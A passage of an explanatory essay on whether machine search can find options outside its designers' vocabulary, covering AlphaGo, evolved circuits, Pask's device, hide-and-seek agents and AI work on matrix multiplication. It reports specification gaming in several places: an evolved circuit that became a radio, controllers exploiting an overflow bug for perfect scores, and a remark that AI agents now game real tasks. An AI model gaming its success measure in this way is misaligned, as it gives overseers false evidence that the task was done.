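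The test was small, and a "correct" answer was the move AlphaZero chose. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters might have improved partly because the examples prompted them to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated solutions would have helped separate this effect from learning the concepts.

### Exploring a space or transforming it

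The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combination puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. Exploration finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is a structured style of thought such as a school of architecture. Transformation changes the rules of the space, so people can have ideas the old rules excluded.

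Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, formalized this account. *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework*, by Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo, sets out his version, which starts with a universe U of all possible concepts and three sets of rules. R scores how well a concept *c* fits the style, T governs how the system moves from one concept to another, and E scores how valuable a concept is. The conceptual space contains every concept whose style score is at least a threshold *k*, written C = {*c* ∈ U | R(*c*) ≥ *k*}. Transforming the space in Boden's sense means changing R. Changing only T or E leaves the space the same but affects which concepts the system finds or how highly it values them.

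If the concepts are single moves and R is the rules of Go, then C is the list of legal moves. Move 37 was on the list, so playing it was exploration. But the same is true of every legal move, including a beginner's mistakes, so this classification does little to explain what was special about move 37.

The concepts can also be whole strategies. Linkola and colleagues cite earlier work that treats policies as the concepts in Wiggins's framework. A policy for Go must give a move for every position, and DeepMind puts the number of possible board configurations at 10¹⁷⁰, so the number of policies has more than 10¹⁷⁰ digits. AlphaGo was still exploring, because the rules determine which policies are legal, but describing it as exploring policies fits its achievement better, since move 37 was a familiar action in an unfamiliar strategy. Nobody can list the policies the way they can list the 362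 actions, or tell a good policy from a bad one without a great deal of play or calculation.

The answer changes if R describes accepted human play instead of the rules of the game. AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a person is to choose a move then gives a rough measure of whether the move is in R. Move 37 is outside R with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 but inside with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and nothing about the move itself determines which threshold to use. Professionals' later play is better evidence, because they began to depart from recorded games earlier in a game and to do it well. Go programs in general seem to have changed what experts regard as reasonable play, even if this one move did not. So the same search can explore within the rules of Go and also help transform how people play it.

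AlphaGo Zero repeatedly changed its own T and E during training, because each round changed the network that guided its search and judged positions, but it never changed the rules of Go. It could find a better use for any of the 361 points, but it could not propose a larger board, because it examined only legal moves on the existing board.

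## Evolved circuits and simulated players that used properties no one had described

A physical circuit has many more properties than its designers describe, unlike the Go board inside a program, which has only the properties that the rules give it. Designers specify which components can connect to which, but usually ignore stray electrical effects and other equipment running in the room. In several experiments since the 1950s, trial and error has produced devices that depended on properties like these.

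### How artificial evolution works

Most of these experiments used artificial evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, explains that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, all of which a computer can provide. The experimenter represents each candidate design as a string of symbols, often bits, and usually starts with a population of random strings. A fitness function scores each candidate. The program copies high-scoring strings more often than low-scoring ones, combines parts of two strings (crossover) and changes a few symbols at random (mutation). It then scores the new population and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of generations.

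The fitness function measures only what a candidate achieves, so a candidate can score well by using any property that affects the measurement, even one the experimenter does not know about.

### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tested his candidate circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). Each configuration of that corner was fully specified by 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² configurations, and the experiment tried at most 250,000 of them.

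The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. One cycle lasts 1,000,000 nanoseconds at 1 kHz and 100,000 at 10 kHz, but a signal passes through a cell in less than five. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or components outside the chip. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible.

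To score a configuration, the equipment loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. For each burst *t*, it measured *i*ₜ, the output voltage accumulated over the burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ Σ *i*ₜ (1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ Σ *i*ₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal constants. The score therefore rose with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Thompson adjusted the constants so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output scored zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. In earlier experiments, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. These failed because the search needs credit for very small improvements.

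Each generation contained 50 configurations. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 members of that generation were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. No configuration in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input. By generation 2,800, only brief glitches remained, and they disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

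Some of the intermediate circuits produced waveforms that would have looked absurd to a digital designer. Designers treat each cell as a logic gate whose output is 0 or 1, and follow rules that keep this description accurate, such as synchronizing the cells with a clock. Thompson enforced no such rules, so the search could use any physical behavior of the cells' transistors.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding as many others as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant made the circuit much worse, even though no neighbouring cell used the output of its logic unit. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic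 coupling, neither of which appears in a diagram of the chip's logic.

The circuit's dependence on physical detail also made it fragile. When he loaded the best configuration into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the population fully adapted to the new region. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type; such chips differ slightly in their delays and capacitances.

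Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had been exposed to. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output was wrong for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

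### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted by unexpected means, but a later search produced a different kind of device from the one the experimenter wanted. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

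The fitness function rewarded an output that was close to 25 kHz and steady in frequency. Transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate, so at first no candidate would have scored above zero. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch, whose very high electrical resistance allowed the circuit to pick up faint signals. Layzell had included the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors.

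Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After Layzell reloaded them, they worked again whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order.

The radio was also an early case of specification gaming, since it met the stated measure of success in a way its author did not want. AI agents now sometimes do the same on real tasks. The radio was unusual because it detected something nobody had given it a sensor for.

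### Pask's device and Cariani's new primitives

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sensor in a comparable way. Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist, built it in the 1950s without artificial evolution or a computer. He placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, they drew more current. Threads that carried none dissolved, so the threads competed for current and over time formed a stable network.

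*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) recounts how Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer tried one night in 1956 or 1957 to make the device respond to sound. They measured its electrical response to noise and rewarded the behaviour they wanted with extra current, which allowed more threads to grow. They did not specify what form the growth should take. By dawn they had a microphone hanging out of the window to pick up the traffic, and Pask announced that the device was "growing an ear". Pask later reported training a network to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from 100 Hz. He also grew networks that could detect magnetism and differences in acidity.

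The evidence for Pask and Beer's device is weaker than for the evolved circuits. The story of that night comes from Beer's recollections, published in 2001, and he could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the device. Pask and Beer also wanted the device to detect sound, though they did not specify the structure that would do so, whereas nobody had wanted the evolved circuits to produce a radio.

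Peter Cariani, a theorist of such devices, used Pask's work to distinguish three ways a system can adapt, which he calls steering, switching and creating new alternatives (Cariani 2014, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*). A system steers when it makes small adjustments to its existing responses. It switches when it changes those responses qualitatively but still uses the same perceptual features and actions. It creates new alternatives when it builds hardware that gives it new internal states, sensors or effectors (parts that act on the world, such as limbs). Samuel's checkers program only steered and switched, because it could not add a measurement of its own. Cariani thinks the same is true of virtually all trainable machines, but counts Pask's device as an exception.

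Cariani regards new sensors and effectors as new primitives, the basic distinctions and actions from which a system builds everything else. In his dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), he argued that computation alone cannot generate them, because a digital computer's behaviour is completely specified. One sign of a new primitive is that a model that used to predict the device's behaviour fails until someone adds a new kind of variable. For example, a model of Pask's dish that included only electric currents would have failed once the dish began to respond to sound.

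The new threads changed the device itself as well as the model needed to describe it. A critic could object that the model was incomplete from the start, because sound waves could always disturb the liquid. But these disturbances had no consistent effect on the output before the training, and the new threads gave them one.

### Hide-and-seek in a simulated world

Simulated systems can also surprise their designers, but for different reasons. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train simulated players to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Players could turn, move by applying a force to themselves, grab the nearest object or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an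 object could unlock it.

The hiders received a reward of 1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No reward depended on using the boxes or ramps.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb into the shelters using ramps. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. Each strategy gave the other team a new problem without anyone writing a new task.

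Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because a player could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

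According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the hiding, chasing and shelters but not this "box surfing". OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. No one had foreseen or listed box surfing, but it was within the vocabulary. The players moved and grabbed, and the simulator already represented all the positions and forces involved. In Cariani's terms, the players had switched to a new combination of existing actions.

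Box surfing was also hard to find. The sequence of strategies depended on large-scale training and on varying the layout between games. With less variation, fewer strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues describe the space of strategies as "inherently bounded" and doubt that players in this environment would go beyond the six they observed. Only people could add new objects to the simulator.

### Errors in the simulator

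The force that made box surfing possible was part of the simulator's design, even if nobody had thought through its consequences. Other systems have exploited programming errors. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 attempt by Robert Feldt to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The simulated brakes pulled on a cable attached to the aircraft, and a good solution had to stop the aircraft without too much mechanical stress. The search almost immediately produced suspiciously good results, because the controllers were creating forces so large that the computer could not store the numbers, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave the controllers perfect scores.

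Whether this behaviour was outside the vocabulary depends on whether we describe the physics Feldt meant to simulate or the program he ran. An enormous force cannot also be zero in that physics, but the program turned a number that was too large into zero, which anyone who read the code carefully enough could have predicted. A simulated agent is therefore limited by the simulator's code, including its mistakes, rather than by the world the code is supposed to represent.

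Another case in the collection shows that removing an action from the action set does not always remove its effect. Researchers were searching for ways to move a small box around a table with a robot arm. They disabled the arm's gripper so that no action could open or close it directly, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweep that hit the box at the right angle to force the gripper's fingers open, so that they held the box firmly.

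Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions because the accounts were striking, so the collection is good evidence that such results happen but little evidence of how often.

### Why a simulation could not have produced the radio

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor, because a programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each component and will include only the stimuli that seem relevant. A simulated circuit could use radio waves only if someone had chosen to simulate them. Taylor (2003) similarly observes in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* that organisms in most artificial evolution systems cannot evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer provided. According to *Metasensor* (2024), sensor evolution in robots often amounts to choosing a combination from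 the designer's library of existing sensors.

Simulations run on physical chips too, but simulated agents don't exploit the hardware as Thompson's circuit did, mainly because digital designers follow the rules that Thompson dropped. These rules prevent small physical differences from changing the results, so a program normally behaves as its code specifies on any working computer.

However, as Turing's argument about surprise implies, a complete description of a system does not guarantee that people can predict its behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had all the code and still did not expect box surfing. The practical difference between simulations and physical circuits is clearer when someone tries to fix an unwanted behaviour. A programmer can correct the line of code that caused it, as Feldt could with the overflow, but an engineer cannot change physics and has to shield the circuit, restrict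 its design or test it under more varied conditions. Bird and Layzell point out that such restrictions can also prevent the search from finding new sensors.

### Was the radio outside the vocabulary?

Layzell described his system in terms of transistors, switches and the strength and frequency of an output signal. Those terms cannot describe a circuit that amplifies signals from a nearby computer, so the radio was outside his vocabulary as well as unlisted and unforeseen. The radio signals raised the circuits' scores, so the search kept the circuits that used them. By contrast, the carpet that a robot gradually wears down is also outside its designers' vocabulary, but the wear has no effect on the robot's learning.

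Layzell's search never left its own set of candidates. The radio was one pattern of switch settings among many, just as move 37 was one of the legal moves, so someone who shared Samuel's view could argue that Layzell had already specified every option. But listing the settings did not specify what each circuit would do, because switch settings do not determine a circuit's behaviour in the way that the rules of Go fully determine a move's effect on the board. When Layzell replaced the transistors in his oscillators with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. The same settings could also work or fail depending on the order in which he had set the switches.

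A better objection is that engineers can extend their vocabulary to cover the properties a circuit used. Layzell simulated one of the circuits that relied on the oscilloscope, representing the instrument as a resistance, and the simulation worked. Ordinary electronics could therefore describe the circuit afterward, but he knew to include the oscilloscope only because the real circuit had stopped working without it. Adding missing properties also sometimes failed. When he simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected them to have, they did not oscillate.

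The radio was outside the vocabulary that Layzell started with, but a textbook on radio could have explained it. It gave the circuit a new way of sensing but not a new way of acting, because the circuit's output was still a voltage that the equipment measured at a fixed point.

*A Matter of Time*, a theoretical paper by López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), defines open-endedness much more strictly than Sigaud and colleagues do. It builds on Cariani's dissertation and on López-Díaz and Gershenson's 2025 model of self-constructing chemical systems. They contrast systems confined to fixed rules that someone else specified with systems that can physically rebuild the constraints on what they do. They call a system open-ended only if it can reconstruct its variables, its ways of measuring, its effectors (its means of acting) and the norms by which it counts as doing well.

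The devices described here meet only part of this standard. The evolved radio acquired a new way of measuring, but Layzell's fitness function supplied its norms and its effectors stayed the same. Pask's threads came closer because they grew, dissolved and regrew after he cut them, but he and Beer still decided what to reward. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer their framework as a research programme for both artificial and living systems, though some other theorists argue that only organisms can gain new affordances (the uses and obstacles that things present to an agent). A system may also not need to meet the whole standard to generate new options. It could find a course of action that its designers had no words for while still pursuing the goal they gave it, as Layzell's circuits did when they earned their scores by picking up radio signals.

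## Matrix multiplication: what changes when the search space changes

Unlike Layzell's circuits, a mathematical object has no properties beyond those that follow from its definition. The possible results of a mathematical search therefore depend heavily on its search space, the set of candidates it could in principle produce. Since 2022, three AI systems have worked on matrix multiplication with very different search spaces: lists of small whole numbers, computer programs, and ordinary text.

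### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B. For example, the top right entry of the product C is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in all. For *n* by *n* matrices, the method takes *n*³ multiplications (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*).

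In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums and differences of entries, so that one product could contribute to several entries of C. Two of his seven products are

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Adding them gives c₁₂, because the two terms in a₁₁b₂₂ cancel. Strassen's method also subtracts m₅ when it computes c₁₁, so it uses this multiplication twice.

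For a single pair of 2 by 2 matrices, Strassen's method is not worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. It becomes useful when applied recursively to larger matrices. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix of 2 by 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies the blocks with seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49 instead of 64. For *n* by *n* matrices with *n* = 2ᵏ, it takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals *n* to the power log₂7. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives this exponent as just under 2.808. When *n* is 1,024, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications and the school method about 1.07 billion. The extra additions slow the method by a constant factor but do not change the exponent.

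This is why researchers put so much effort into tiny matrices. In Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams points out that people find it hard to think of the best method for a 100 by 100 matrix, but can turn a fast method for small matrices into one for large matrices. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It is at least 2, because the product has *n*² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

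### An algorithm as a sum of products

Three lists of numbers describe each multiplication in a method like Strassen's. The list *u* gives the coefficients of the entries of A, *v* gives the coefficients of the entries of B, and *w* gives the multiple of the product to add to each entry of C. If we take the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, then m₅ has *u* = (1, 1, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 0, 0, 1) and *w* = (−1, 1, 0, 0).

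The product *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w* is a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, whose entry at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) is *uᵢvⱼwₖ*. Matrix multiplication is itself a tensor T, which has a 1 wherever the product of the *i*-th entry of A and the *j*-th entry of B belongs in the *k*-th entry of C, and a 0 everywhere else. For 2 by 2 matrices, T has 64 entries and eight of them are 1. An algorithm with *r* multiplications is then a way of writing

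T = *u*₁ ⊗ *v*₁ ⊗ *w*₁ + … + *uᵣ* ⊗ *vᵣ* ⊗ *wᵣ*

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that any such sum of *r* products for *n* by *n* matrices gives the bound ω ≤ log *r* / log *n*. So one can look for faster algorithms by looking for shorter sums.

### AlphaTensor's moves

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated this search as a single-player game. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes the game as a Markov decision process whose state is a tensor, initially T. On each move, the player chooses *u*, *v* and *w* and subtracts *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w* from the current tensor. A player who reaches a tensor of zeros in *r* moves has found an algorithm with *r* multiplications. AlphaTensor learned to play by reinforcement learning, training for a week on 64 of Google's specialized chips.

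For ordinary arithmetic, DeepMind restricted the entries of *u*, *v* and *w* to five values: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A move for 2 by 2 matrices consists of 12 such entries, so there are 5¹² possible moves, or about 244 million. A move for 4 by 4 matrices consists of 48, which gives 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 3.6 × 10³³, compared with at most 362 on any turn in Go.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where even numbers count as 0 and odd numbers as 1. Each of a move's 48 entries can then only be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴⁸ moves, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The method does not carry over to ordinary arithmetic, because a sum that equals T modulo 2 may have entries that are off by an even number. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did no better than 49 multiplications.

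People improved on some of AlphaTensor's other results almost at once. *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022), a forum post from the week after DeepMind's announcement, links to a reply by Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer. They multiplied 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications instead of AlphaTensor's 96.

### AlphaEvolve's programs

Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searched for programs instead of moves. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes the procedure, which resembles Thompson's artificial evolution of circuits. But a language model reads the programs and proposes changes, so the mutations are not random. AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that people give it, whereas some later agents rewrite their own code.

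For matrix multiplication, the programs were themselves search procedures that adjusted the numbers in *u*, *v* and *w* until the sum matched T. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a "meta-search". The meta-search produced a method that uses 48 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers (which include *i*, the square root of −1). The method also works for real numbers, which are a special case. For methods that can be applied recursively to any matrices, the record had stood at 49 since Strassen's paper. Applying the new method recursively gives an exponent of about 2.792.

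### Could AlphaTensor have found the same method?

AlphaTensor could not have produced AlphaEvolve's method in the form DeepMind published, because the published *u*, *v* and *w* contain fractions and multiples of *i*, and AlphaTensor's moves allowed neither. No amount of search could have overcome this limit in its action set, whereas AlphaGo could have played any legal move after enough search.

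However, the same method can be written with different numbers. For example, doubling every entry of *u* and halving every entry of *v* leaves *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w* unchanged. A change of coordinates in A, B and C can also turn one method into another with the same number of multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) used such a change to remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method. The new version still needs division by 2, which AlphaTensor's whole numbers do not allow.

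Rescaling does not always remove a fraction. The same paper converts another of AlphaEvolve's methods, which multiplies a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix with 63 multiplications. One product in the converted version is (a₂₁ + a₂₄)(b₁₇ − b₃₇ + b₄₇), and the method adds or subtracts half of it in five entries of the result. Every non-zero entry of the corresponding *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w* is therefore ½ or −½. Whole numbers multiplied together give whole numbers, so no rescaling could turn this product into one of AlphaTensor's moves.

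None of this rules out another 48-multiplication method for 4 by 4 matrices that uses only the integers from −2 to 2. Such a method would also have to work modulo 2, but AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47 multiplications there, so this requirement doesn't exclude it. The restriction to five values prevented AlphaTensor from expressing AlphaEvolve's method, but it may not be why AlphaTensor stopped at 49. AlphaTensor may have failed to find a good sequence of moves when each turn offered 10³³ possibilities.

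DeepMind could also have relaxed the limit with a small change to the code, allowing ½, −½, *i* and −*i* as well. This would have raised the number of moves for 4 by 4 matrices to 9⁴⁸, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, and made good moves harder to find. Searching over programs avoids some of this difficulty, because a short program can generate thousands of numbers of any kind without selecting each one from a fixed list.

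A search over programs still depends on the scoring method people give it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem in which researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that worked for every whole number *n*, but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for every perfect square. Some of its programs generated the right answer directly, while others happened to work without identifying the principle behind it. For other values of *n*, the construction was only sometimes the best possible, and the scoring did not reward improvement there.

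### The exponent is 9/4

Shorter sums for 4 by 4 matrices did little to lower the best bound on ω, which was already far below 2.792. By 2024, researchers had brought it down to about 2.3713 with the laser method, which works with very large tensors instead of small matrices. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported a further improvement. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that ran for about five hours and returned a bound on ω, which a separate program checked in exact fractions. People had already fixed the form of the proof, so this search could only find better numbers to put into it.

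OpenAI's models soon found a different proof. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) reports a bound on the exponent ω below 2.258 in late September, a bound of 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October, and a proof on 24 November that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

The October proof uses polynomials. Multiplying *f*₀ + *f*₁*t* by *g*₀ + *g*₁*t* in the usual way takes four multiplications. But the product has only three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it. We can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the three pairs of values and recover the coefficients. In general, polynomials with *a* and *b* coefficients need only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications of this kind instead of *ab*. Multiplying a polynomial by a constant is the same operation as multiplying a row of numbers by a single number, which is the simplest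 kind of matrix multiplication.

OpenAI's proof starts with large polynomial products, which take relatively few multiplications, and breaks them into simple ones that it can reassemble as matrix products. Amanov and colleagues describe the main step, which turns one product of a polynomial *f* with a long polynomial *g* into three products of *f* with shorter polynomials. The lowest and highest coefficients of *g* provide two of these, and a limiting argument provides a third in between. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, repeating steps of this kind produces growth of *a*^(4/3) when *f* has *a* coefficients. In effect, about *a*³ multiplications are enough to multiply matrices with *a*^(4/3) rows. Multiplying matrices of that size requires about (*a*^(4/3))^ω multiplications, so 4ω/3 is at most 3 and ω is at most 9/4.

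This first proof showed that fast methods exist, but it did not produce a list of *u*, *v* and *w* or give a method of a usable size. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then constructed an explicit identity like Strassen's and applied it recursively. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave an explicit algorithm. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended it to every field, meaning every number system where addition, subtraction, multiplication and division follow the usual rules.

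Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the steps in OpenAI's October proof could give a bound below 9/4, but a different technique might still have done so. OpenAI's November proof ruled this out. Maier explains that it works by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI proved the value of the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which two separate checking programs accepted.

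AlphaTensor could never have produced the November result that no algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. A finished game gives one algorithm for one size of matrix, and an unfinished game shows only that AlphaTensor did not find a shorter one. The November result covers infinitely many algorithms, so no list of *u*, *v* and *w* can express it. AlphaTensor's moves could be extended to include ½ and *i*, but no extra numbers would let the game express this result.

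### What a general model searches

OpenAI's model did not have a predefined set of mathematical moves. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results released on 6 October 2026, including the 9/4 bound, to an internal general-purpose model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

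The model still has an action set, because at each step it chooses one piece of text from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 pieces, there are 10^5,000,000 possible texts a million pieces long. They include every proof that fits in that length, in English or in Lean, along with every mistaken proof and an overwhelming amount of nonsense. This action set is as fixed as AlphaTensor's, but it excludes almost nothing that a mathematician could write down. The practical limit is the model's ability to find a proof, and it usually failed to find one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, which took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing each.

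People also chose the 4,000 problems. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, observes that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, for example by asking for an extremely distant digit of π, but that very few are worth attention. A model that can write any text can also write any question, so the limit on which questions it addressed came from OpenAI's prompts rather than the model's action set.

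In at least one case, the model answered an important question that nobody had asked. The November proof needed a theorem about how hard it is to test whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this theorem gave the first proof that circuits of logic gates for such a problem must grow faster than in proportion to the length of the input. OpenAI had not noticed this, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after the paper was public. The model had proved the theorem only as a step towards the result it had been asked for, much as Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" follow from the programmer's own, though here the programmers had not asked for the step.

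### Do AI systems mainly find counterexamples?

If AI systems solved open problems mainly by finding counterexamples, their success might be like AlphaTensor's on a larger scale. A fast search can disprove a conjecture that no object of a certain kind exists by finding one. A general proof, by contrast, has to cover infinitely many cases at once.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this idea by ranking open problems according to how often mathematical papers mention them. AI systems and people together had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were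 counterexamples.

These shares depend on which problems people gave to the models, and conjectures are usually famous because experts believe them. The comparison with human results on the same list partly accounts for this, and it does not support the idea that AI systems depend especially on counterexamples.

Some counterexamples are established by proving that a suitable object exists, rather than by trying candidates until one works. Xie describes OpenAI's counterexamples to two conjectures of Irving Kaplansky about how multiplication behaves in certain algebraic systems. Their constructions involve random choices or searches with parameters as large as *e*^300,000, a number with more than 130,000 digits. No computer could run through candidates of that size, so the model had to use a proof.

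### Are theorems already contained in the axioms?

A critic could accept all these results and still deny that they are new. In a formal system, the axioms and rules of inference determine which statements have proofs. Given unlimited time, a simple program could find every valid proof by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. On this view, OpenAI's proof was already among those strings, just as move 37 was already a legal move, and the model only picked it out.

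But people's proofs are on the same list. Long before 1969, the laws of arithmetic implied that Strassen's seven products would work, but nobody knew how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications until he found them. If OpenAI's proof is not new because the axioms imply it, then neither is Strassen's method or any other theorem that people have proved.

This reply does not prove that machines are original. Someone could consistently hold that people and machines only discover mathematical truths and never create them. But then the axioms give no reason to treat people and machines differently, and we still need to describe what changes when either finds a proof. A theorem can follow from the axioms and still be very hard to find. With 100 symbols, there are 10^2,000 strings of only 1,000 characters, and OpenAI's November paper is 111 pages long. OpenAI's theorem about lists is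 a smaller example, since its consequence for circuits followed from a paper OpenAI had published, but OpenAI missed it.

The mathematician David Bessis points to the originality of finding good concepts, which the list of proofs leaves out. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. Axioms determine what follows from a definition, but not which definitions are worth making. If finding good concepts is the hardest creative work, a system could prove many theorems and still do little of it.

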